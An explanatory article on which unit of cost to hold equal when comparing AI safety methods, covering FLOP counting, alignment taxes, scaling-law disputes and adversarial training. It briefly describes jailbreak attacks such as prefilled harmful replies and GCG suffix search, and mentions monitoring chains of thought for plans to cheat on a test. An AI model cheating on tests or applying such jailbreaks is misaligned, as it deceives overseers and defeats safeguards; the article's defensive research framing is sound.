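# Which unit of cost to hold equal when comparing AI safety methods

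## What it means to match safety methods on cost

Developers of large language models have several ways to make a model less likely to give harmful answers, and all of them use computing power. Some methods use it once, before the model goes into service, while others use it every time somebody asks the model a question. Almost any method improves with more computing power, so researchers who want to know which method works better try to hold cost equal. They first have to choose a unit of matching, which is the quantity they hold equal. It can be floating-point operations (FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic done), tokens, passes through the model, answers generated, seconds or dollars. The choice can determine which method appears to work better, because two methods that are equal in one unit may differ several-fold in another.

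A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A forward pass runs the model once over its input to predict the next token, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes. Inference, the use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters so that the output comes closer to the desired one. Engineers usually estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference.

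### Three ways to make one model safer

Suppose a chat model sometimes explains how to build a weapon when a user words the request cleverly. The developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples in which it refuses such requests. This uses extra compute only before deployment, to prepare the examples and to run the forward and backward passes of training. Preparing the examples can take very little compute. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method that draws safety examples out of the model itself, needs about 13 minutes per model on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and developers can reuse the examples in later rounds of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a query takes as much compute as it did before, unless the model has learned to write longer or shorter answers.

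Best-of-N sampling does not change the model. For each query, the system generates N complete answers (samples), a second model scores each one for safety, and the user sees the one with the best score. Nearly all of the cost recurs with every query.

The developer can also add a classifier, usually a smaller model, that reads each exchange and blocks the harmful ones. It has a one-off training cost and a per-query running cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also tests a cheaper design called a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to intermediate numbers the protected model already computes.

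| Method | Extra compute before deployment | Extra compute on each query |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Preparing the examples, then forward and backward passes over them | None |
| Best-of-N | Training the scorer, if no suitable one exists | N − 1 further answers and N scorings |
| Classifier | Training the classifier | One reading of the exchange |

Developers often use several safety methods together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing study and deployment of systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters. Deciding which layer of such a system should get additional compute requires a common unit of cost, just as choosing between competing methods does.

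### Fixing the budget or fixing the result

A researcher can give every method the same budget and compare safety. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Saffron-1* for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, using a 1-billion-parameter scorer. Their attack began the model's answer with ten tokens of a harmful reply. At a budget of about 90 TFLOP (a TFLOP is 10¹² operations), roughly half of the attacks succeeded against best-of-N. The rates were about 0.7 and 0.8 against two tree-search methods, which score partial answers and pursue the promising ones, because those methods call the scorer far more often. The exact success rates given for the tree searches are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 prompts. The gap between 0.5 and 0.7 would then be six or seven attacks. The budget also covers only inference, so it leaves out the compute used to train the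 new scorer in Qiu and colleagues' own method, which learned from 4 million token-level safety ratings.

The other way is to fix the result and compare costs. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) sets the performance of best-of-8 as its target, though this target covers alignment in general, not only safety. The method uses a reward model, which scores text, to choose the next token at selected points in an answer. Steering about 20% of the tokens reached the target at roughly twice the cost of ordinary generation, which is a quarter of the cost of best-of-8.

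We can compare two methods' safety at equal cost, or their cost at equal safety. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, a Google Research paper on how the field measures efficiency, call these procedures "two sides of the same coin", and *FBS* (2026), a paper on faster language models, treats them as equivalent. They are equivalent only over a limited range. Suppose that more spending always buys more safety, and that at some budget A stops 80% of attacks while B stops 60%. Then A is also the cheaper way to reach any level above 60% and up to 80%, since A reaches it within the budget and B doesn't. The result doesn't show which method is cheaper for a target of 90%, because B might reach it at lower cost, or A might never reach it. Dehghani and colleagues give the same warning about training speed, where a method that reaches one quality level twice as fast as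 its rival may be slower to reach a slightly higher level.

Some methods also have a cost that can't be easily adjusted. A developer can raise N by one, but a finished classifier has a fixed cost per exchange, which may not match the common budget. The researcher then has to compare costs at equal safety or resize one of the methods, which can handicap it. Dehghani and colleagues describe a compute-matched comparison in which the baseline, the language model BERT, was shrunk to 20 million parameters, while the proposed model had 425 million. They also reject the common claim that one method does almost as well as another at a fraction of the training cost. Such a claim holds neither performance nor cost equal, and the more expensive method might also do better at the lower budget if somebody tuned it for that.

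### When a change of unit reverses the ranking

Let $u$ be a method's cost in the first unit and $k$ its conversion factor, the amount of the second unit it uses for each unit of the first. Its cost in the second unit is then $k \times u$. Method A is cheaper in the first unit and dearer in the second when

$$u_A < u_B \quad \text{and} \quad k_A u_A > k_B u_B .$$

Dividing the second inequality by $k_B u_A$, which is positive, gives the condition for a reversal:

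$$\frac{k_A}{k_B} > \frac{u_B}{u_A} .$$

The right-hand side is A's advantage over B in the first unit. A does worse than B in the second unit if A's conversion factor exceeds B's by more than that advantage.

Suppose method A writes 1,000 tokens per query with a large model and method B writes 4,000 with a small one. A uses a quarter as many tokens as B. But if the large model does 10 units of arithmetic per token and the small one does 2, A uses 10,000 units per query and B uses 8,000. The ranking flips because the large model does five times as much arithmetic per token, while B writes only four times as many tokens. If the small model did 2.5 units per token, the two methods would tie on arithmetic, and above that A would use both fewer tokens and less arithmetic.

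When both methods have the same factor, the left-hand side is 1. The right-hand side is always greater than 1 because A uses less of the first unit, so the ranking cannot reverse. For example, two fine-tuning recipes that run on the same model with texts of the same length will rank the same in tokens and in FLOPs (the next section gives the formulas), so a researcher can report either unit.

How steering compares with best-of-8 depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and steering intervenes at 20% of them, the reported figure, scoring ten candidate tokens each time. (The 500 and the ten are round numbers for illustration.) Steering generates one answer and makes 1,000 calls to the reward model, while best-of-8 generates eight answers and makes 8 calls. Steering therefore generates an eighth as many answers but makes 125 times as many reward-model calls. Neither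 count covers all the computation, so *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* compares the methods on total computation.

Conversion factors can also chain. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) expresses generation speed as

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{FLOPs per second}}{\text{FLOPs per token}} .$$

To convert tokens to seconds, multiply by the FLOPs per token divided by the FLOPs per second that the hardware achieves. Two methods can do the same amount of arithmetic per token but take different amounts of time if one keeps the chip busier. Because this conversion factor depends on the hardware and software as well as the method, a researcher has to measure it in the setting where the comparison takes place.

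In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unit of cost changes a ranking. They ranked 14 open-weight language models by correct answers per 1,000 output tokens on three reasoning tests, none of which concerns safety, and then replaced output tokens with other costs. Using total tokens hardly changed the order, with a rank correlation between 0.987 and 1.000, where 1 means identical orders. Using elapsed time lowered the correlation to 0.899 on one test and 0.270 on another. Comparing only the two token counts would therefore have wrongly suggested that the unit made no difference.

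The size of the budget can also flip a ranking, even when the unit stays the same. Dehghani and colleagues' experiments with Vision Transformers, a type of image classifier, include flips caused by the unit and flips caused by the budget. The researchers enlarged a small model either by adding layers (depth) or by making each layer bigger (width), and recorded accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

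| Model | Billion FLOPs per image | Milliseconds per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, smaller | 0.92 | 0.16 | 45.2 |
| Wide, larger | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3 |
| Deep, 32 layers | 2.98 | 0.43 | 58.8 |
| Deep, 48 layers | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8 |

The 32-layer model and the larger wide model are almost equally accurate, so this comparison holds the result roughly fixed. The wide model uses 1.49 times as many operations. But much of the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel, while the 32-layer model has to run its layers one after another, so it takes 1.83 times as long per operation. Because 1.83 is greater than 1.49, the 32-layer model uses fewer FLOPs but takes longer overall, as the condition predicts.

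Even when cost is measured in FLOPs throughout, the winner can change with the budget, because the two curves of accuracy against cost cross. At 0.92 billion operations the wide model scores 45.2%, while linear interpolation between the two nearest deep models gives about 44.0% for depth. At 4.4 billion, depth leads by 61.8% to 58.3%. To find out whether the unit or the budget caused a reversal, a researcher can restate the costs of one pair of finished runs in the other unit. If the order flips, the unit caused the reversal. If the order flips only with larger or smaller runs, the budget caused it, and the remedy is to report results over a range of budgets. In the *Saffron-1* experiment, the curves for best-of-N and the tree searches did not cross within the range tested, so the ranking in FLOPs does not depend on the choice of 90 TFLOP.

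### The origin of the point in "The Efficiency Misnomer"

Safety researchers inherited this problem from the wider field. By 2021, papers on new model architectures routinely claimed efficiency based on one number, FLOPs in computer vision and parameter count in language processing. Dehghani and colleagues compared three architectures by parameters, FLOPs and throughput (examples processed per second), and found that the ranking changed with the measure.

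The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters at each layer. It therefore has few parameters for its quality and looks good by parameter count, but it does a lot of arithmetic with each one. The Switch Transformer has a very large number of parameters in separate blocks and sends each token through only a small part of them, so it looks poor by parameter count and good by FLOPs and speed. The standard Transformer lies between them in arithmetic per parameter, which is the factor that converts parameter count to FLOPs. The paper compares architectures in which this factor varies widely. Among variants of a single architecture, most indicators rise and fall together, although the depth and width experiment is an exception.

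Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single cost indicator is enough. They advise authors to plot quality against every available indicator and to claim efficiency only for the exact setting tested. They consider parameter count the most misleading measure when used alone. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a safety paper that compares combinations of defences at different stages, follows part of this advice by reporting both total parameters and the delay that the defences add to an average response. It uses the parameter count to estimate memory, a use that Dehghani and colleagues accept.

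### Leike's three alignment taxes

Safety researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one the alignment tax. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the term to cover developer time, extra compute, lost performance and money, which are all different units. Jan Leike, then head of a safety team at OpenAI, separated them in the post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The post was online by 6 January 2023, when a discussion of it began, according to GreaterWrong's *Alignment Tax* page.

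The performance tax is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it started from. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and, by the time of the post, about three months for a comparable effort. Fine-tuning mostly adds development work and delay, while best-of-N mostly adds compute on each query, so a comparison that counts only one tax is biased towards one of the methods.

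Leike proposes expressing the performance tax in compute. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. This is matching at a fixed result, but the result is performance rather than safety. In his examples, a model that always needs best-of-2 has a 100% tax, and a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks has a tax he calculates as 4 × 10% = 40%.

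The second figure, 40%, is wrong by the standard of the first because it counts all the compute the model uses on the hard tasks, including what it would have used on them anyway. Best-of-2 on every task uses 200% of the original compute, which is 100% extra. Best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks uses 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130%, which is 30% extra, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*. Elsewhere in the same post, Leike counts only the extra, so alignment work that costs 1% of a model's development budget before tax costs 11% after a 1,000% tax. In general, best-of-N on a share $p$ of tasks is a tax of $p(N-1)$.

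Even the 30% is based on the number of tasks, which assumes they are all equally long. If the hard tenth of tasks uses three times as many tokens per task as the rest, it accounts for a quarter of the original compute, and running best-of-4 on it adds 75% to the total. Scoring the answers and finding out which tasks need the extra attempts takes more compute still.

The conversion must also be done separately for each ability, and losses can be very uneven. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured them in a single model with 4 billion parameters after preference training, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. Performance stayed within 5 points of the original on an extraction task, fell a little on a task with output in the JSON data format, and fell severely on a routing task. Each task would need its own T, and the routing task may not have one, since extra samples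 help only if some of them are right.

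## Counting floating-point operations

Leike proposes stating a tax as a percentage of extra compute, which requires a way to count compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers usually estimate the count from the size of the model and the amount of text it processes, rather than recording operations as the machine runs.

### Where 2N and 6ND come from

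Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimates that later papers commonly use. They apply to a dense transformer, a language model that uses every parameter for every token. Nearly all of its parameters are weights in large matrices. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters. (The N in best-of-N is a different quantity. From here on, a lower-case n stands for the number of answers.)

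The backward pass does two multiplications of the same size at each matrix. One works out how the error depends on the weights, which determines how to change them. The other works out how the error depends on the matrix's input, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Each takes about 2N FLOPs per token, so the backward pass takes 4N, and a training token takes 6N in all. Training on D tokens therefore costs

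$$C \approx 6ND .$$

A model with 8 billion parameters uses 16 billion FLOPs to read or write a token and 48 billion to train on one. Prompt tokens take as much compute as answer tokens, so a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt takes 16 TFLOP. The 90 TFLOP budget in Qiu and colleagues' jailbreak test is enough for their 8-billion-parameter model to read or write about 5,600 tokens, if none of the budget is used for scoring.

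### What each safety method costs

Kaplan and colleagues' estimates cover only ordinary training and inference, but we can use them to calculate how many floating-point operations a safety method needs by listing its forward and backward passes.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest case. If a developer trains the 8-billion-parameter model twice on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, D is 10 million and training takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. D includes the prompts. Developers often compute the training error on the answers alone, but this saves very little computation because the error signal still has to travel back through the prompt tokens.

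In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let R be the number of parameters in the reward model. Each token of an answer then goes through four steps:

1. The model generates it, for 2N FLOPs.
2. The reward model reads it, for 2R.
3. A reference model reads it, for another 2N. This is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and the training program uses it to penalise the model for drifting too far.
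4. The model trains on it, for 6N.

The total is 10N + 2R FLOPs per token, or 12N if the reward model is as large as the main one. Supervised fine-tuning takes half of that 12N, and reinforcement learning also tends to use more tokens. With 10,000 prompts and eight 500-token answers to each, reinforcement learning takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, eight times as many as the supervised run, even without counting the prompts. Some algorithms also train a value model, which predicts the final score from a partial answer, and this adds at least 6N per token if the value model is full-sized. Some train several times on each answer, which also adds at least 6N per token.

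The developer could instead keep the best of every eight answers and fine-tune on those. Each token in the training set then takes 8 × (2N + 2R) floating-point operations to produce and 6N to train on. If the two models are the same size, the total is 38N, so applying 6ND to the training set would count only 16% of the operations.

A developer can also leave the original weights fixed and train only adapters, which are small extra matrices beside them. An adapter might have 20 million parameters, one four-hundredth of the model's 8 billion, but training only the adapter reduces the arithmetic by just a third. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, which takes 2N operations per token. The backward pass still carries the error signal through the fixed weights, which takes another 2N, and skips only the calculation of changes to those weights. The total is therefore about 4N per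 token instead of 6N. Using the 20 million trainable parameters as N in 6ND would understate the operation count about 270-fold.

Best-of-n repeats the whole query n times and runs the scorer on each result, which takes 2n(N + R) floating-point operations per token of prompt and answer. Best-of-8 takes 16 times as many operations as a single answer if the scorer is as large as the model, and 9 times as many if the scorer has 1 billion parameters.

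| Method | FLOPs per token | For an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6N | 48 billion |
| Adapters only | About 4N | 32 billion |
| Reinforcement learning, equal-sized reward model | 12N | 96 billion |
| Best-of-8, equal-sized scorer | 32N | 256 billion |

Only the last of these costs recurs on every query.

### Where two honest counts differ

The 2N estimate leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the text before it. The model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × context length × width FLOPs per token, where width is how many numbers the model holds for each token at each layer. They left this term out because it was small for most of their models on texts of 1,024 tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers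 and a width of 4,096, the attention term at 1,000 tokens is 0.26 billion FLOPs, under 2% of the 16 billion for the weights. At 100,000 tokens it is 26 billion, so a safety monitor that reads a transcript of that length does more than two and a half times as much arithmetic as the 2N estimate.

Embedding layers cause a second difference. The input layer stores a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. The output layer is usually the same size, but the model multiplies by all of its weights to score every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 4,096, each layer has about 0.52 billion parameters, or 6.5% of the model. Counting both layers overstates the arithmetic by that share, and counting neither understates it by about the same amount.

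The share is larger in small models, and scorers are often small. A 1-billion-parameter scorer with the same vocabulary and a width of 2,048 has 0.26 billion parameters in its input layer. It has no large output layer because it produces a single score. It therefore does about 1.5 billion FLOPs per token, while 2N gives 2 billion.

Caching makes a bigger difference than either. A server can store the intermediate results of reading a prompt and reuse them whenever the same text appears again. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 tokens of safety instructions before every conversation, and a typical question and answer total 600 tokens. Without caching, the instructions add 16 TFLOP to a query of 9.6 TFLOP, an increase of 167%. With caching, the server only has to compute the new tokens' attention to the instructions, and the increase is about 3%.

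Prompt caching can reverse a ranking. With a 4,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, and ignoring scoring and attention, best-of-8 uses 576 TFLOP if the model reads the prompt eight times and 128 TFLOP if it reads it once. A rival method that writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a single answer uses 136 TFLOP either way. Best-of-8 therefore uses slightly less compute than the rival with caching and about four times as much without it.

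Training has a similar ambiguity. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. The machine then does up to 8N FLOPs per token, although the formula still gives 6N. Comparisons between training methods remain valid if both use the same program, but comparisons between training and inference can change by up to a third depending on which count is used.

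Synthetic data makes it unclear where a FLOP count should start. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes the safety examples, each token takes 140 billion FLOPs to generate and 48 billion to train an 8-billion-parameter model on once. If the developer discards three out of four examples, generation takes 560 billion FLOPs per token kept. A count that starts with the finished dataset therefore leaves out most of the FLOPs. But other developers may reuse the dataset, and counting all of the generation toward the first model would overstate the compute they need to apply the method.

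### The Kaplan and Chinchilla dispute

The embedding convention contributed to a well-known disagreement, outside safety research, about how to divide a training budget between model size and text. Because C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model size with the lowest prediction error grows as $C^{0.73}$. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found $C^{0.50}$, and used the result to build a model called Chinchilla. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text under the first law, and 3.2 times as much of each under the second. Developers who followed the first law trained models that were too large for the amount of text they saw.

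Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes during a run. Pearce and Song (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024) traced much of it to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding layers out of both model size and compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues had included them.

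Leaving out embeddings changes the exponent because they make up most of a very small model and very little of a large one. Leaving out a constant share of the parameters would not have changed it. On Pearce and Song's fit, non-embedding parameters make up about 22% of a model with 7 million parameters and 75% of one with 70 million. Suppose these are the best sizes for two budgets, the second 100 times the first. With all parameters counted, size rises tenfold and compute 100-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Without embeddings, size rises 34-fold and compute 340-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. Leaving out embeddings also changes which model looks best at each budget, because their compute is no longer counted, and that pushes the exponent up further.

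Pearce and Song simulated training runs from the Chinchilla formula over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, left out the embeddings, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when fitted to total parameters and 0.74 when fitted to non-embedding parameters. Only the count differed between the two fits, so the counting convention changed the conclusion.

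Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the count explains less of the gap. They reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected features of the set-up one after another. The table gives the exponent after each change.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
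|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay fitted to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting the output layer closes a little under half of the gap to the final figure on one dataset and a little under 40% on the other. Most of the remaining gap comes from the warm-up, the opening phase when training steps grow to full size, and from settings that suited large models better than small ones. Learning-rate decay, the originally suspected cause, has little effect.

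The two papers differ partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which became 0.73 after they adjusted for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted figure, while Porian and colleagues mainly explain the raw one. Porian and colleagues also used about a thousand times as much compute, and they point out that Pearce and Song missed the warm-up problem. Their evidence on how much each cause contributed is better, but both papers agree that the count was a cause. The papers also define N differently. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, while Porian and colleagues leave out the input embeddings, which is more accurate for estimating FLOPs because those embeddings do almost no arithmetic.

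A counting convention that distorts one study may be harmless in another. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the Chinchilla results with different parameter counts and found that the main conclusions barely changed, although some deliberate errors, chiefly additive or systematic ones, did change them. Omitting embeddings from very small models is an error of that kind, because embeddings make up a smaller share of the parameters as models grow.

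Porian and colleagues also published how much compute their experiments used, which helps in deciding whether to count preliminary runs. A scaling experiment with a constant learning rate took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about half the 2.99 × 10²⁰ taken by one with a decay schedule for each run. But the constant-rate experiment relied on a search for good settings that took another 2.04 × 10²⁰. Counting the whole search raises its total to 3.58 × 10²⁰, more than the decay experiment. Porian and colleagues used the settings on two datasets, and splitting the search between them lowers the total to 2.56 × 10²⁰, which is again less than the decay experiment. They add that, in hindsight, a search taking 0.14 × 10²⁰ would have found similar settings. A safety paper that reports only its final run leaves out this kind of compute, which favours whichever method took the most tuning.

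### Sparse autoencoders at equal FLOPs and at equal width

Safety research also has an example of a reversal between FLOPs and parameters. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to see what a language model represents internally. This small network rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, ideally ones a person can interpret. The number of features on the list is the autoencoder's width. An ordinary autoencoder checks every feature for every token, so a longer list requires more arithmetic.

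*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) borrows a remedy from mixture-of-experts models such as the Switch Transformer. In those models, the N in 2N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. A switch autoencoder divides its features among several "experts", and a router picks one expert for each token. The paper compares it with the ordinary TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k strongest features for each token.

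"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" uses the language model GPT-2 small to compare switch autoencoders with a TopK autoencoder that has 24,576 features. The first comparison holds FLOPs per token roughly equal by giving each expert 24,576 features, so a switch autoencoder with eight experts has 196,608 in total. The switch autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, and in further runs they often matched TopK with about a tenth of the training compute. The second comparison holds the total number of features equal by dividing the 24,576 features among 16 to 128 experts. The switch autoencoders then did far less arithmetic but reconstructed the activations consistently worse than TopK.

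Mudide and colleagues suggest that the experts waste capacity by learning the same features. Each token goes to only one expert, so several experts may need their own copy of a common feature, and 5 to 10% of the features had a near-duplicate. How much this matters depends on which part of the model the autoencoder reads. With eight experts and equal width, switch autoencoders captured 98.7% of the variation in the main stream of numbers that runs between layers, measured at layer 8, and TopK captured 98.9%. For the output of that layer's feed-forward block, the figures were 73.3% and 78.2%.

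Equal FLOPs is the right comparison for a laboratory short of training compute. Equal width suits a team that will examine the features one by one, because at equal FLOPs an eight-expert autoencoder has eight times as many features to label, some of them duplicates.

The paper's largest reduction in FLOPs also depends on a counting convention. Mudide and colleagues write that switch autoencoders can cut FLOPs per token by a factor of up to 128, because they treat the router's parameters as negligible. With 128 experts, the router makes up only 0.26% of all parameters but a quarter of the active ones, since every token passes through the whole router and only one expert. Keeping the router in their formula gives a reduction by a factor of 96. With 16 experts, the router is negligible, and the factor is 15.9.

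### A small model that reasons longer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A developer can often complete a task with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons for longer, and the longer text may give the monitor more reasoning to check.

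At equal FLOPs, the number of tokens a model can write is inversely proportional to its parameter count. A 32-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 4,000 both use 64 TFLOP, not counting attention. If the two were matched on tokens instead, the small model would lose the extra reasoning that might make it easier to monitor.

The count should also include the compute the monitor uses to read each model's text. A monitor with 8 billion parameters adds 16 TFLOP for the large model and 64 TFLOP for the small one, which brings the totals to 80 and 128 TFLOP. The small model would have to stop at 2,500 tokens to match the large model's total. If it needs more tokens than that to do the task as well as the large model, the developer is using extra compute for whatever gain in monitorability the longer text brings.

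*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a standard Gemma model with a version that drafts whole blocks of text and then refines them. The two were about equally easy to monitor, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. The paper treats this difference in length as a possible confounder, because earlier work had found longer chains generally easier to monitor. A comparison at equal length might therefore favour DiffusionGemma. It would not hold FLOPs equal, though, because a model that goes over each block several times spends more than 2N FLOPs on every token it finally writes.

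### What FLOPs capture and what they miss

A FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware, so two laboratories running the same method on different chips can report the same number, and a reader can check it with the formulas above. FLOPs can also be added across stages. The supervised run in the earlier example used as much arithmetic as 30,000 queries of 16 TFLOP each, a comparison that can't be made directly in training tokens or samples.

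A count of floating-point operations is a poor guide to speed. It leaves out the time a chip spends moving weights from memory, which often limits text generation. It also doesn't show how much of the work can run in parallel, which is what made Dehghani and colleagues' deep and wide image classifiers differ in speed. The count is a poor guide to memory use too. Adapters save only a third of the arithmetic but far more of the memory, because a training program stores several extra numbers for each weight it changes.

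FLOP counts leave out human work, which biases the comparison between human and automated feedback. Suppose a method needs 10,000 judgements on texts of 1,000 tokens. The count is zero if people make them and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs if a 70-billion-parameter model does, which is nearly three times the count for the supervised run. The automated method therefore appears to use more resources, even if it takes far less money and time in practice.

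Finally, outsiders can't apply the formulas to a model whose developer keeps N secret, and they may not see all of the model's text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer on deployed models, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return a summary of their reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. A researcher who tests a safety method on such a model can report how many tokens the method used, but must guess the model's size to convert that count to FLOPs.

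## Counting training tokens, gradient steps and forward passes

Papers that compare training methods often hold the number of training tokens, examples or gradient steps equal, which is simpler than holding FLOPs equal. A gradient step, also called an update, is one change to the model's weights. For each step, the training program reads a batch of examples, computes the average change based on them, and applies it. An epoch is one run through the whole dataset. The program logs all these counts, so a researcher can report them without knowing the model's size.

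Holding training data equal also rules out better data as the reason one method outperforms another. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used such a comparison to test whether simulated attacks during training make a model harder to jailbreak than fine-tuning alone does. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without the attacks, then tested it with GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points after training with the simplest simulated attack and by 2.5 points after training without one. With 40 test prompts, those drops amount to 25 prompts and one prompt, so the simulated attacks clearly mattered. Although the data was equal, training with the attacks took more compute because it required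 extra passes through the model.

### What each count leaves out

A token count leaves out model size (the N in 6ND) and the number of passes the method makes over each token. "Tokens" can also mean either the length of the dataset or the total amount of text processed, and after ten epochs the second is ten times the first.

A step count leaves out batch size. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B trains for 1,000 steps with four examples in each batch, and Pythia-1.4B trains for 800 steps with eight. Llama takes more steps but processes fewer examples, 4,000 compared with Pythia's 6,400.

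A count of forward passes leaves out the size of the model and the length of the text. Of Xhonneux and colleagues' two training methods, CAPO uses 552,960 passes and CAT uses 234,000, a ratio of 2.4. But CAPO cuts texts off at 128 tokens and CAT at 256, so if every text reached its limit, CAPO would process only 1.2 times as many tokens.

Counting forward passes is especially misleading when a comparison includes both training and inference. A model needs about 300 forward passes to write a 300-token answer, but in training the answer already exists, so the model reads all 300 tokens in a single pass. The amount of arithmetic is about the same in both cases.

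### Searching for an attack before each update

Adversarial training is the method for which these differences matter most. The training program first looks for a change to the input, or to the model's internal state, that would make the model misbehave. It then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right],$$

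where $x$ is the request, $y$ the desired answer, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $L$ the error. The inner maximum has no exact solution, so the program approaches it in K small steps, each of which needs its own passes through the model.

For a language model, the search can be continuous or discrete. A continuous search adjusts the numbers inside the model directly. CAT changes the numbers that represent the tokens of the prompt, and latent adversarial training (LAT) changes those in later layers. Each inner step takes one forward and one backward pass, so an attacked example takes K + 1 of each, including the update itself. In FLOPs, the search is a little cheaper than this suggests. Like adapter training, it can skip the calculation of changes to the model's weights, so an inner step takes 4N operations per token. The total is

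$$C = 4NK + 6N \quad \text{per token.}$$

With ten inner steps, this comes to 46N, or 7.7 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. If the developer trains only adapters, the last term falls to 4N and the ratio rises to 11.

A discrete search looks for text that a user could type. R2D2, an adversarial training method built on GCG, runs a backward pass to estimate which token substitutions are promising and then tries 512 of them in separate forward passes. Its five inner steps take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes in total. The table gives the compute needed for one 256-token example when the developer trains all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

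| Training method | Updates | Forward / backward passes | TFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | 1 / 1 | 12 |
| Continuous search, K = 1 | 1 | 2 / 2 | 20 |
| Continuous search, K = 10 | 1 | 11 / 11 | 94 |
| Discrete search, K = 5, 512 candidates | 1 | 2,566 / 6 | About 10,500 |

At equal steps, all four methods appear to cost the same.

The table describes an attacked example, but a developer doesn't have to attack every example. CAT attacks 8 of the 64 in each batch and uses the rest to keep the model helpful. It also trains twice on each attacked example, once towards the safe answer and once away from the harmful one. If $s$ is the share of examples attacked, the average number of forward passes per example is

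$$1 + s(K+1),$$

and the number of backward passes is the same. For CAT this gives 1 + 11/8, or about 2.4, far below the 11 in the table.

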